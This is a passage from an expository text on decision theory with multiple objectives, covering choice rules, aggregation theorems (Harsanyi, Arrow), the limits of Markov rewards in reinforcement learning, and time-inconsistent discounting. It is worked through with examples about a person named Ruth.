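Staying is best if w is below one half, and moving near her parents is best if w is above one half. At exactly one half, both score 5.5 and the village scores 4.5. The village is never best, so Levi's rule excludes it, even though neither other option beats it on both objectives.

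If Ruth decides that her family deserves a weight of at least 0.6, only moving near her parents remains permissible, so she can make this choice without deciding on an exact weight.

Comparing options two at a time would not show that the village is impermissible. The village is better than moving near Ruth's parents for weights below one quarter, and better than staying for weights above three quarters. She may therefore choose the village from either pair, but not from all three options, because no weight is both below one quarter and above three quarters.

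If several options remain permissible, Levi lets the person choose among them by a further standard, such as safety, but this can bring cycles back. *Sequentially Rationalizable Choice* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2007) describes an arbitrator who chooses between ways of dividing something. The arbitrator first checks whether either division is Pareto better than the other, meaning better for someone and worse for no one, and considers fairness only if neither is. Suppose division C is Pareto better than A, A is fairer than B, and B is fairer than C. The arbitrator then chooses A over B and B over C for fairness, but C over A because it is Pareto better.

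Manzini and Mariotti find this procedure entirely reasonable. In an earlier paper, *A theory of vague expected utility* (2004), they showed that an incomplete ranking combined with rules of thumb could explain all cyclical patterns of choice, as well as violations of independence.

### Different objectives for different menus

In another kind of model, different objectives determine different choices. Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, describe a person by several complete rankings of all the options. The model fits her behaviour if, for every menu, her choice is the best available option according to at least one ranking.

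For example, a diner might choose chicken when the menu offers only steak and chicken, but steak when it also offers frog's legs. A single ranking of the dishes cannot produce both choices, but two rankings can if the diner uses one when frog's legs are on the menu and the other when they are not. The switch makes sense if frog's legs are a sign of a good kitchen, where the steak is more likely to be worth ordering.

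Another of their examples is closer to a conflict of values. A person acts as morally as possible unless this requires too great a personal sacrifice, in which case she does whatever is best for herself. Suppose the most moral option on a small menu requires a sacrifice she can accept, so she takes it. If the menu gains a more moral option that requires too great a sacrifice, she switches to the most selfish option. When that selfish option was already on the small menu, adding an option she does not choose has changed her choice between two others.

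This flexibility is also the model's main difficulty. Kalai and colleagues prove that n − 1 rankings can fit any pattern of choices among n options. The proof starts with an option b that the person does not take from the full menu. Each of the other n − 1 options gets a ranking that puts it first and b second. If she takes some option other than b from a menu, the ranking with that option first explains her choice. If she takes b, the menu must lack at least one option, because she does not take b from the full menu. A ranking that begins with a missing option then makes b the best one available.

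Ruth chooses once from each of the three pairs of Sunday plans and once from the full menu of three, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 = 24 possible patterns of choice. A single ranking can produce only six of them, one for each order of the plans, but two rankings can produce all 24. Knowing that Ruth has two objectives, in this sense, therefore doesn't help predict what she will choose. Neither does a single utility function that gives a score of one to exactly what a person did.

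### Limiting the number of objectives

One way to make the model testable is to allow only a few rankings. Kalai and colleagues prove that as the number of options, n, grows, the proportion of choice patterns that fewer than n − 1 rankings can fit approaches zero. Explaining someone's choices among twenty options with two or three rankings would therefore be a substantial finding, because so few rankings could not fit almost any other pattern.

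However, the number of rankings is a poor measure of how simple a person's reasoning is. Some restaurant customers always order the second-cheapest wine. Kalai and colleagues prove that modelling a rule of always taking the second-best option in some order requires log₂ n rankings, rounded up, where n is the number of options. Such a customer's choices therefore require three rankings for eight wines and four for sixteen, although the customer follows one short rule.

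The mismatch is greater for a voter who always chooses the middle candidate on a left–right scale. With 100 possible candidates, the model needs more than 40 rankings, and at most 91. Kalai and colleagues suggest a more natural explanation, in which the voter balances two opposed considerations in every election. Their model can't express this because it applies only one ranking to each menu. They also concede that counting rankings is a crude test. Their explanation of the diner appeals partly because it is easy to say when each ranking applies, and they recommend research on models with more of this structure.

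Attila Ambrus and Kareen Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, studied models in which several utility functions contribute to every choice. These "selves" are present in a person at the same time, so they correspond to subagents rather than to periods of a life. The way the utility functions combine can depend on the menu. Ambrus and Rozen measured how irregular a person's choices are by counting departures from menu independence. Under an additional assumption about the scale of the utility functions, they found that five functions per departure are enough in nearly all cases. The number of functions needed thus depends on how irregular the behaviour is, not just on how many options there are. Their result also shows that letting every objective contribute to every choice rules out little by itself, because a modeller who can keep adding functions can accommodate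 more and more departures.

### Fixing how the objectives combine

Manzini and Mariotti obtain a more restrictive model by applying two criteria in the same order to every menu. The first criterion removes options from the menu, and the second selects one from the shortlist that remains. An investor might first discard portfolios that are too risky compared with the others, then pick the remaining portfolio with the highest expected return.

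They illustrate cyclic preferences with a commuter who compares routes first by traffic and then by length. Route C is the shortest, A is next and B is the longest. Route B has less traffic than C, but he can't compare the traffic on any other pair. He chooses A over B because A is shorter, B over C because B has less traffic, and C over A because C is shorter. When all three are open, he first rejects C because B has less traffic, then chooses A because it is shorter than B.

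The same model cannot explain a commuter who takes B whenever only one other route is open, but a different route when all three are open. If he takes B over A and B over C, neither A nor C can have less traffic than B. Neither can eliminate B by length either, because it would have done so when it and B were the only open routes. B must therefore survive both steps when all three are open.

This argument excludes twelve of the 24 possible patterns for three options. The remaining twelve are the six that fit a single ranking and six that contain a cycle. Adding more criteria does not allow the excluded patterns, because no number of criteria could eliminate B. Even with unlimited criteria, Manzini and Mariotti's model is therefore less flexible than Kalai and colleagues' model.

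For larger menus, they prove that two criteria in a fixed order can explain a person's choices if and only if the choices pass two tests:

- **Expansion:** if she chooses an option from each of two menus, she also chooses it when the two menus are combined.
- **Weak WARP** (a weak form of the weak axiom of revealed preference): if she chooses steak over fish when these are the only dishes, and also chooses steak when the menu includes a large selection of pizzas, she does not choose fish when it includes only some of those pizzas.

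An observer can apply both tests without knowing what the criteria are. Butler and Pogrebna found that choices systematically violated consistency when menus expanded or contracted, so two criteria in a fixed order may not explain everyone with cyclical preferences. Levi's rule can also violate the expansion test, since Ruth may choose the village from either pair but not when all three options are available.

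### Tying objectives to what an observer can measure

Passing these tests shows that some pair of criteria would produce the choices, but not that the person uses traffic and length. If a modeller may define "traffic" as whatever makes the model fit, the word adds nothing to the explanation. If the traffic and length of each route are measured, more choices could contradict the model. For example, a commuter who repeatedly takes the longer of two routes with equal traffic would be evidence against it, even if some other pair of criteria could explain his choices.

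Ruth's health objective could depend on her blood sugar in the same way. Loyalty to her family is harder to measure. Counting visits to her parents would treat a lunch she had promised to attend the same as any other visit, and so miss part of what she cares about. A measurable objective makes the model easier to test, but a poor measure can make the model fail even when Ruth does have that objective.

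It also matters whether the person noticed all the options. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) model an AI adviser that may misread the menu. Its recommendations can depend on the menu even though it has one fixed ranking. In one example with three options, the recommendations reveal the order of only two. Kops and Tsakas note that the same results apply to human advisers.

A second objective, politeness, can explain why Ruth took the last slice of cake only when there was also a fruit tart. But she would have made the same choices if she always preferred cake to nothing and had not noticed the slice when it was alone on the table. To tell these explanations apart, an observer would have to find out whether she saw the slice when it was alone.

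## Combining several objectives into one decision

Suppose that Ruth has a free weekend and cares about two things, her family and her own life in town. She can spend the weekend at her parents' house, spend it in town with her swimming club, or do some of each. The journey takes hours, so splitting the weekend gives her less than half of what each full weekend would:

| Weekend | Family | Own life |
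|---|---|---|
| With her parents | 10 | 0 |
| In town | 0 | 10 |
| Split | 4 | 4 |

The unanimity rule doesn't rank these weekends, because in any pair, each weekend is better on one objective. All three are Pareto efficient. To choose, Ruth needs a rule for trading one objective against the other.

### Weighted sums, products and worst cases

The most common rule is a weighted sum. If the weight on her family is w and the weight on her own life is 1 − w, the weekends score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. At least one of the first two scores is always 5 or more, so the split weekend never scores highest.

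On a graph with one objective on each axis, the split weekend lies below the straight line that joins the two full weekends. It is in a concave region of the Pareto front (the set of Pareto efficient options). Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalar reward is not enough* that no linear weighting favours options in such regions. Weighted sums also make Ruth's choice change abruptly with a small change in the weights. She stays in town all weekend if the weight on her family is 0.49, but spends all of it with her parents if the weight is 0.51.

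Two other rules do select the split weekend. The Nash product, from John Nash's 1950 theory of bargaining, multiplies each option's scores, which gives 16 for the split weekend and 0 for the other two options. The worst-case rule uses only each option's lowest score, which is 4 for the split weekend and 0 for the others.

The Nash product depends on where each scale has its zero. If every score in the table were ten points higher, the products would be 200, 200 and 196, and the split weekend would come last. In Nash's theory, zero is what each party gets if the talks fail. This has a clear meaning when two people bargain, because they can walk away from each other. But Ruth's loyalty to her parents and her love of swimming belong to the same person, so it is unclear what outcome would correspond to failed talks.

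The worst-case rule compares the level of one objective with the level of another. If we add five points to the family scores alone, the lowest scores become 0, 5 and 4, and the rule selects staying in town for Ruth. The rule also depends only on each option's lowest score, so it ranks a weekend that scores 4.1 on both objectives above one that scores 4 for her family and 100 for her own life.

Adding five points to every family score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the options, because every total rises by the same amount. But doubling the family scores has the same effect as doubling the weight on her family, so the weights mean nothing until someone fixes the units.

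### A coin toss between the extremes

Ruth could also toss a coin between the two full weekends. On average this gives her 5 on each objective, which is better than the split weekend's 4 and 4. Whether the coin toss is really better depends on whether she applies her rule to the average scores or to each outcome separately:

| Rule | Split weekend | Coin toss, rule applied to the average scores | Coin toss, rule applied to each outcome and then averaged |
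|---|---|---|---|
| Equally weighted sum | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Nash product | 16 | 25 | 0 |
| Worst case | 4 | 5 | 0 |

The weighted sum gives 5 either way, because the average of a sum equals the sum of the averages. The other two rules favour the coin toss when applied to averages and the split weekend when applied to individual outcomes.

If policies are judged by their average scores, the complaint that weighted sums overlook compromises is weaker. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, proves that when an agent can choose its policy at random, every Pareto efficient policy maximises some weighted sum of expected scores. Random mixtures fill in the dents in the boundary, and the split weekend is no longer Pareto efficient because the coin toss beats it on both objectives. But no weights single out the coin toss, which ties with both full weekends at equal weights and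 loses to one of them at any other weights. Critch lists among the limits of his result that weights alone can't pick out a particular compromise on a flat stretch of the boundary.

Averages matter more when a choice is repeated. If Ruth faces fifty such weekends, alternating between her parents and the town actually gives her an average of 5 and 5 per weekend, while splitting every weekend gives her only 4 and 4. But if her father's eightieth birthday falls on the same weekend as the club's championship, a coin flip will make her miss one of these one-time events completely, even though its expected result is still 5 and 5.

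### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for weighted sums is a theorem that John Harsanyi proved in 1955. He had a society of several people in mind, but the mathematics is the same for several objectives. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, states it with three conditions:

- Each objective ranks lotteries in line with the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.
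- The overall ranking satisfies the same conditions.
- If every objective is indifferent between two lotteries, so is the overall ranking (Pareto indifference).

The overall value of any lottery p must then be

V(p) = c + w₁V₁(p) + w₂V₂(p) + …

where V₁(p) is the lottery's expected score on objective 1, and so on, the weights are fixed numbers, and c is a constant.

Ruth's weekend shows why. Suppose that her parents offer to visit her in town, which would score exactly 5 on each objective. The coin toss has the same expected scores, so each objective is indifferent between the visit and the coin toss. By Pareto indifference, Ruth must be too. If F is her overall value for a pair of scores, and she maximises its expected value, then

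F(5, 5) = ½F(10, 0) + ½F(0, 10)

The worst-case rule violates this equation, because the left side is 5 and the right side is 0. Similar equations hold for all other lotteries, and only a weighted sum plus a constant satisfies them all.

Someone who prefers the worst-case rule must therefore reject one of Harsanyi's conditions. Which one depends again on whether they apply the rule to outcomes or to averages. If Ruth applies it to outcomes, she prefers the visit to the coin toss even though the two options have the same average on each objective, which violates Pareto indifference. If she applies it to averages, she finds the two full weekends equally bad but prefers a coin toss between them to either one, which violates independence.

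Violating Pareto indifference doesn't seem unreasonable here. Ruth may want to avoid any weekend on which she completely neglects something she cares about, and neither objective measures this. A defender of weighted sums can add balance as a third objective, scored by the lower of the other two. If each original objective has a weight of 1, any weight above one half on balance makes the split weekend the best of the original three. This reconciles Ruth's preference with the theorem, but it relies on the same freedom to invent objectives that makes models with several objectives hard to test.

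Harsanyi's conditions also leave the weights open. They even allow negative weights, which is partly why Pitis chose Pareto indifference. If the only person who cares about a choice is a sociopath, the group may want to do the opposite of what he prefers. Ruth might likewise give a negative weight to spite. A stronger Pareto condition requires the overall ranking to favour an option that one objective prefers and no other opposes, which makes all the weights positive.

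Applying the theorem to one person raises a further difficulty. The theorem treats scores as a record of attitudes to risk, so family scores of 10, 4 and 0 mean that a guaranteed split weekend is exactly as good for her family as a 40 per cent chance of a full weekend with her parents. We can ask a person how she feels about such a gamble, but it is much less clear that her loyalty has its own attitude to risk.

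### Arrow's theorem within one person

Kenneth Arrow's theorem, from 1950, concerns rules that use only each objective's ranking of the options and no scores. Suppose that there are at least three options and at least two objectives. Arrow proved that no rule can do all of the following:

- produce a complete and transitive overall ranking, however the objectives rank the options
- rank A above B whenever every objective does
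- rank A against B using only how each objective ranks those two, and not how it ranks other options
- prevent any one objective from deciding every comparison on which it has a preference

Choosing the Sunday plan that won on most objectives failed because it made Ruth's preferences cyclic. Always putting health first, and using pleasure and family only to break ties, fails because health alone decides whenever the plans differ on it. This may be more acceptable in a person than in a society, since a recovering alcoholic who puts sobriety before all else isn't overruling other people. But if Ruth treated her health that way, she would skip lunch at her parents' house whenever doing so improved her blood sugar even slightly.

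Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible combination of rankings, but Ruth's objectives may never disagree in the ways that cause trouble. In *Collective Dynamic Choice*, Jackson and Yariv (2011) examine a case of more limited disagreement, where several people, or several motives in one person, vote on a shared stream of benefits over time and differ in how patient they are. They prove that majority voting, like any other non-dictatorial voting rule that respects unanimity, still produces cycles unless the available streams are severely restricted. The voter with middling patience therefore does not always decide the majority vote, which would have prevented cycles.

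The usual way to escape Arrow's theorem is to use scores and assume that the scales of different objectives are comparable. Scores alone don't help. If the units are arbitrary, we can double all the scores for Ruth's own life without changing anything about her. An equally weighted sum, which had tied the full weekends at 10, now gives 10 to her parents, 20 to the town and 12 to the split. A weighted sum therefore makes sense only if a point for her family is worth a definite number of points for her own life. The worst-case rule needs comparable levels. The Nash product doesn't need a common unit, since doubling one objective's scores doubles every product and leaves their order unchanged, but it does need a meaningful zero for each objective.

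It is hard to say what would make the scales comparable. One could ask Ruth how much of her life she would give up for an afternoon with her parents. If her answers were stable and consistent, they would set the exchange rate between the scales, but then she would already have a single utility function and wouldn't need a rule for combining objectives. If her answers vary with the question, they give several exchange rates and no reason to choose one.

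One could instead rescale each objective so that the best option on the menu scores 1 and the worst scores 0. The two full weekends then tie with a total of 1 each. If the menu also includes an option Ruth would never take, a weekend spent quarrelling with her parents, which scores −10 for her family and 0 for her own life, the tie breaks. The quarrel is now the worst option for her family, so the weekend in town rises from 0 to 0.5 on that objective. Its total becomes 1.5, while the weekend with her parents stays at 1. Ruth now stays in town because of an option she would never take, so this method makes her choice depend on the menu.

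Neuroscience might supply a scale if the brain converted every motive into a common currency. Vamplew and colleagues accept that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a brain region involved in valuing rewards, may contain something like this currency. But they note that the exchange rate between it and a person's drives changes with context, since food is worth more to someone who is hungry. A model could include hunger in the state of the world and use a fixed rate for each level of hunger. This is harder for family loyalty, because nobody has a list of the circumstances that affect it.

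### Whether a single reward is enough

AI researchers have argued about the same assumption in terms of rewards. Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hypothesise that intelligence and its associated abilities arise from maximising a scalar reward, meaning a single number at each step. They accept that an agent may have several objectives but hold that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of them. To illustrate how many abilities one simple reward might produce, they imagine an agent that gets a point for every round pebble it collects. To collect more, the agent may have to learn about tides, invent tools and persuade people to help.

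Vamplew and colleagues deny that scalar rewards suffice. They argue that weighted sums can't select options in the concave parts of the Pareto front, and that no scalar can represent a strict order of priority among objectives. They add that an agent that learns each objective separately can adapt at once if priorities change, because it has already learned how to pursue other combinations, whereas an agent that has only observed one combined number has no basis for adapting. They also find the pebble collector alarming, because it resembles the thought experiment in which an AI consumes all available resources to make paperclips.

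Vamplew and colleagues' biological argument is weaker. They point out that animals pursue food, water, safety and company separately, and that dopamine signals whether a reward was unexpected, not how much total reward the animal is getting. But they accept that evolution selects for a single objective, reproductive fitness. If selection for one objective produced animals with many drives, a scalar reward might produce an agent with many objectives. They allow for this possibility, but think it more practical to design the separate objectives than to wait for an agent to develop them.

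The two sides are partly answering different questions. Silver and colleagues ask what kind of training could produce intelligence, but for an AI meant to serve Ruth, it matters more whether one reward can describe what she wants. Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, had addressed this earlier, claiming that maximising the expected total of a scalar signal captures all that we mean by goals and purposes. Bowling and colleagues, who identify five conditions on preferences that determine when Sutton's claim holds, stress that it is separate from the hypothesis about intelligence. *Reward is enough* could be right about how intelligence arises even if no scalar reward described Ruth correctly.

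### Goals that no Markov reward can express

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove which multi-objective goals a scalar reward can express when it is Markov, meaning that it depends only on the present state and action. They count a goal as expressed only if the reward ranks all policies in the same order as the goal does. Requiring only that the reward make one chosen policy the best would be too weak, because some Markov reward does this for any policy that picks a definite action in each state. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complicated environment, so the reward must also rank imperfect policies correctly.

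On this stricter definition, a Markov reward can express a multi-objective goal only if the goal amounts to maximising a weighted sum of the separate rewards. Skalse and Abate give four goals that fail this test, illustrated here with Ruth's health and pleasure:

| Goal | What it would mean for Ruth |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | Pursue health first, and use pleasure only to break ties |
| Worst case | Raise whichever of the two has the lower expected total |
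| Counting thresholds | Reach an acceptable level on as many objectives as possible |
| Constraint | Maximise pleasure, provided that health stays above a minimum |

The exceptions are goals that reduce to something simpler. For instance, if no policy could push Ruth's health below the minimum, the constraint would have no effect and a reward for pleasure alone would be enough.

This result resembles Harsanyi's but doesn't follow from it. Harsanyi considered every lottery over a finite set of outcomes, while Skalse and Abate considered only the lotteries that policies can produce in a given environment, which may have infinitely many possible courses of events. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) also identifies goals that no Markov reward can express. It provides efficient algorithms that check whether a suitable reward exists in a finite, fully known environment and construct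 one if it does.

Markov rewards generally can't express two other kinds of goal, even when there is only one objective. Someone who dislikes risk may prefer a certain total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Skalse and Abate show that a Markov reward can't express this caution about totals. It also usually can't express goals about what the agent could have done, such as "you should always be able to return to the start". For example, Ruth may want to live within an hour of her parents in case they fall ill. If they stay well, the events of her life are the same whether or not she could have reached them, so a reward for events can't capture her goal.

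Skalse and Abate don't allow the modeller to add anything to the state. If the state could include running totals for family and for her own life over a fixed number of weekends, a final reward equal to the lower total would express the worst-case rule for outcomes exactly. No amount of memory would make it possible to express the rule for averages, because a reward-maximising agent values a coin toss between two policies at the average of their values. It therefore can't prefer the coin toss to two policies that it considers equally good, as the rule for averages sometimes requires. No scalar reward can express strict priority either, since strict priority allows no loss of expected health, however small, in exchange for any amount of pleasure, and this violates the continuity condition. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) offers an axiomatic framework for sequential decisions with such priorities.

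### How consistent objectives produce broken plans

If Ruth accepts a weighted sum despite these limits, a new problem appears once her choices extend over time. Suppose that she has two objectives that value money equally. Both discount exponentially, one with a factor of 0.9 per step and the other with 0.5, so neither would ever reverse a plan on its own. With equal weights, the combined value of one unit t steps away is

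D(t) = ½(0.9ᵗ + 0.5ᵗ)

Offer Ruth a choice between 10 at some date and 12 one step later. What matters is how much value the extra step costs her, which is the ratio D(t + 1)/D(t):

| Steps until the 10 arrives | Combined factor for the extra step | What the 12 is worth at that date | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 8.4 | 10 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9.1 | 10 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 10.1 | 12 |
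| 10 | 0.90 | 10.8 | 12 |

When both sums are ten steps away, Ruth plans to wait for the 12, but she takes the 10 when it arrives. The impatient objective contributes half of the combined value of an immediate reward but only about 0.3 per cent of the value of one ten steps away, so her plans for distant rewards depend almost entirely on the patient objective.

Jackson and Yariv prove that any weighted sum of this kind is biased towards the present if it gives positive weight to at least two objectives with different discount factors. They also show how a person could discount hyperbolically even though each of her motives discounts exponentially. If discount factors are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the combined weight on a reward t steps away is the average of δᵗ over that range, which is the hyperbolic function 1/(1 + t).

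Replacing the weighted sum with the worst-case rule or some other formula doesn't help. *Collective dynamic choice* (2015), the published version of their paper, states that if time preferences differ at all, every Pareto efficient and non-dictatorial way of combining the utility functions is time-inconsistent. Ruth can follow one objective alone, sometimes choose against what all of them favour, or be inconsistent.

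The theorem depends on Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency, which requires stationarity, meaning that delaying both options by the same amount never changes the choice. But Halevy's experiments showed that people can violate stationarity and still keep their plans. Ruth breaks her plan because she combines her objectives anew each day, with equal weights. If she still used the weights left over from the day she made the plan, she would wait for the 12.

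In *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014), Jackson and Yariv report experiments in which people chose streams of payments for others who discounted at different rates. Three-quarters of the choosers were biased towards the present, and fewer than 2 per cent were time-consistent. About a third acted as if they maximised total payoffs, and the rest also cared to varying degrees about how the payoffs were distributed. So people who combine conflicting time preferences do usually choose inconsistently over time. But these choosers were combining other people's preferences, on terms set by the experimenters, so the experiments don't show that Ruth's own impatience comes from combining motives with different discount factors.

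### Weights that depend on the past

Pitis illustrates how bad the result can be with an agent that must choose at every step between work and play. Play is worth 0.5 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.5. Work is worth 0.3, with a discount factor of 0.9. The agent adds the two values, which gives:

| Plan | Value today |
|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 |
| Always work | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 3.20 |
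| Play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But the same table applies tomorrow, so the agent plays again. It ends up always playing, which is the worst of the four plans.

A short calculation shows the cause. Let V₁ and V₂ be the values of events from tomorrow onwards under the two objectives. Today the agent values these events at w₁γ₁V₁ + w₂γ₂V₂, because each objective discounts them by its own factor. Tomorrow it will value them at w₁V₁ + w₂V₂. If the objectives conflict and both weights are nonzero, the two formulas rank all options the same way only if γ₁ and γ₂ are equal. Pitis proves in general that, when discount factors may differ, no overall ranking that depends only on the present state can satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions, Pareto indifference and consistency over time.

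He fixes this by multiplying each weight by its objective's discount factor at every step. If both weights are 1 today, tomorrow's weights are 0.5 for play and 0.9 for work. Always working is then worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing once more before working is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.70 = 2.68, so the agent keeps to its plan.

The reward for playing now depends on what came before, so it is no longer Markov, even though the separate rewards for work and play are. Adding the whole history to the state would solve this but make the state enormous. Pitis's method needs only one extra number per objective, its accumulated discount. With constant discount factors like these, the numbers depend only on how many steps have passed. If the discount factors depended on the state or action, the numbers would also depend on what the agent had done.

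However, the consistent agent works for ever because of what it preferred on the first day, since play has only about 0.3 per cent of the total weight after ten steps. Ruth's life has no obvious first day whose weights should govern the rest. Pitis argues against letting the earliest preferences rule indefinitely and proposes "historical discounting", which gradually shifts influence from old weights to new ones. This departs slightly from consistency and raises the question of how much an earlier self should count against a later one. He also leaves open how fast the combined agent should discount, which he calls a normative question, and warns against accepting an answer just because it seems to work.

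### Weights that follow predictions

Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that all parties agree on the probabilities. Critch drops this assumption and considers Alice and Bob, who own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and none at 0. Alice is 90 per cent sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90 per cent sure that it will look green.

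If the robot splits the cake equally, the result is worth 20 to Alice and 20 to Bob. Suppose it instead promises to give Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green. Each is 90% sure of getting the cake, which is worth 30 to them, so each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 and prefers this bet to an equal split. A robot that looks at the cake and then maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights can't offer the bet, because it makes the same choice whatever the colour. It gives everything to Bob if Alice's weight is below a third, everything to Alice if her weight is above two-thirds, and half to each in between. Tie-breaking rules at exactly a third or two-thirds don't help.

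Critch proves that a policy is Pareto efficient for such parties only if it uses each party's own beliefs to judge what is good for that party and multiplies each party's weight by the probability that the party gave to what the machine has since observed. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, their weights become proportional to 0.9 and 0.1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, against 20 for a split, so the robot gives her the whole cake, as promised. Small differences in accuracy compound with each observation. If one party gives each observation a probability of 0.6 and the other gives it 0.5, ten observations turn equal weights into about 86 and 14 per cent.

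Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, give a compact proof. They imagine that a hidden coin toss has decided whether the world works as Alice believes and her goals are the right ones, or it works as Bob believes and his goals are. The coin's probabilities equal the starting weights. The best policy for this imaginary world is Pareto efficient for the real Alice and Bob. As the machine observes more, it updates its estimate of how the coin landed, and that estimate gives the new weights. If Alice and Bob share the same beliefs, observations don't change the estimate, so the weights stay fixed and the policy maximises Harsanyi's weighted sum.

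The bet is efficient only according to the parties' own beliefs before the robot looks at the cake. Whatever the cake's colour, one party gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas an equal split would have given them 40 in total. Pitis objects that such bargains are socially worse when the machine knows more than the people it serves, and recommends trying to bring their beliefs together first. Critch acknowledges that giving one party everything it wants is also Pareto efficient, so efficiency doesn't guarantee a deal that both would accept. Critch also acknowledges that if the machine has to learn the parties' beliefs and goals from them, they may have reason to misreport both.

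Within one person, this shifting of weights matters only if her motives come with different beliefs. Suppose Ruth's concern for her health comes with the belief that her next blood test will be bad, and her love of food with the belief that it will be fine. A good result would give her reason to think that cake does her less harm than she feared. But Critch's rule would also give pleasure more weight from then on, simply because it came with the better prediction. He suggests that if people do combine their outlooks in this way, the shift might feel to them like finding the answer to a moral question. Ruth might become convinced that she had always cared too much about her health, even though she had learned only her blood sugar level.

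## Changes of mind over time as a game between successive selves

On Sunday evening Ruth wants to swim before work on Friday, but she can only get out of bed and do it at six on Friday. Economists treat Sunday Ruth and Friday Ruth as different players. Each self chooses only what Ruth does in its own period, but has preferences about everything that follows. The selves can disagree even if Ruth has a single motive, because each one discounts rewards by their distance from its own date. Strotz was the first economist to study such preferences, and his successors turned the analysis into an "intrapersonal game".

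### Two formulas for impatience

Under exponential discounting, the selves never disagree. The best-known alternative is hyperbolic discounting, which gives a reward t steps away the weight

d(t) = 1/(1 + kt)

where a larger k means more impatience. The formula grew out of research on animals. The psychologist Richard Herrnstein found that animals divide their effort between two sources of reward in inverse proportion to the delays. The psychiatrist George Ainslie pointed out that the value of a reward would then follow a hyperbola as the delay grows. An animal should therefore prefer a small early reward when it is close, but a larger later one when both are far off. Ainslie reported such reversals in pigeons in 1974.

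Economists often use a simpler formula, called quasi-hyperbolic or beta-delta discounting. An immediate reward has a weight of 1, and a reward t steps away has a weight of βδᵗ. δ works like γ in the exponential formula, and β, which is below 1, reduces the weight of every later reward. Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced the formula in 1968 to study how much each generation saves for the next. Laibson applied it to the successive selves of one consumer in *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997).

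The formulas differ in how much of its value a reward keeps when it moves one step further away:

| Delay before the move | Exponential (γ = 0.9) | Hyperbolic (k = 1) | Beta-delta (β = 0.6, δ = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 steps | 90% | 50% | 54% |
| 1 step | 90% | 67% | 90% |
| 2 steps | 90% | 75% | 90% |
| 10 steps | 90% | 92% | 90% |

With the hyperbolic formula, Ruth becomes gradually less patient about Friday as Friday approaches. With beta-delta, she compares any two future dates as an exponential discounter would, and her plan can change only when one of the rewards becomes immediate. Neither formula describes the half or more of Halevy's students who were time consistent.

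### Joining a gym

*Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives a small example of a reversal. Suppose Ruth can join a gym, which gives her a reward of −1. At the next step she can exercise, for a reward of −16, and one step later she receives a reward of 30. She can go home instead of joining or instead of exercising, and then nothing more happens. She discounts hyperbolically with k = 1, so the weights on the three steps are 1, 1/2 and 1/3.

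Before she joins, the whole plan is worth

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = −1 − 8 + 10 = 1

Going home is worth 0, so she prefers to join and exercise. Once she has joined, she has already paid the 1, and the rest of the plan is one step closer:

−16 + 30/2 = −16 + 15 = −1

Now she prefers to go home, although she has learned nothing new. Moving one step closer doubled the weight on the effort, from 1/2 to 1, but raised the weight on the benefit only from 1/3 to 1/2.

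What Ruth does depends on how she deals with the reversal. Skalse and Abate define three kinds of policy:

| Policy | How she chooses | What she does | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | At each step, finds the plan that looks best from now and takes its first action | Joins, then goes home | −1 |
| Sophisticated | Takes the best action given what she will really do later | Goes home without joining | 0 |
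| Resolute | Keeps to the plan that looked best at the start | Joins and exercises | 1 |

Under exponential discounting, all three policies are the same as the ordinary best policy. The last column favours the resolute person because it uses the preferences she had at the start. Exercising is a mistake according to her preferences after joining. Skalse and Abate leave open which kind of policy describes people best, and the same person could be naive about exercise and sophisticated about alcohol.

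A resolute person also has to remember when she made her plan. Suppose Ruth will face a choice between 2 at once and 3 one step later. If she plans when the choice arrives, she compares 2 with 3/2 and takes the 2. If she planned two steps earlier, she compared 2/3 with 3/4 and decided to wait for the 3. So a resolute policy can require different actions in the same state. Naive and sophisticated people don't need this memory, because they judge every choice from the present.

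### Solving the game backwards

A sophisticated person can decide what to do by backward induction. She first predicts what she will do at the last decision, then takes that as given when she considers the decision before it, and continues back to the present. Strotz described the problem as finding "the best plan among those that he will actually follow".

For example, suppose Ruth buys a cheese that improves with age. Eating it would be worth 4 this week, 7 next week and 13 the week after, when it must be eaten. Her last real decision comes next week, when she will compare 7 with 13/2 = 6.5 and eat the cheese. Waiting this week therefore means getting 7 next week, which is worth only 3.5 to her now, so she eats the cheese at once for 4.

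A naive Ruth does better. She plans to wait for the 13, which is worth 13/3 ≈ 4.3 now, so she leaves the cheese alone this week. Next week she changes her mind and eats it, when it is worth 7. In the gym example, foresight saved Ruth a wasted fee, but here it makes her give in early because she knows she would give in later anyway.

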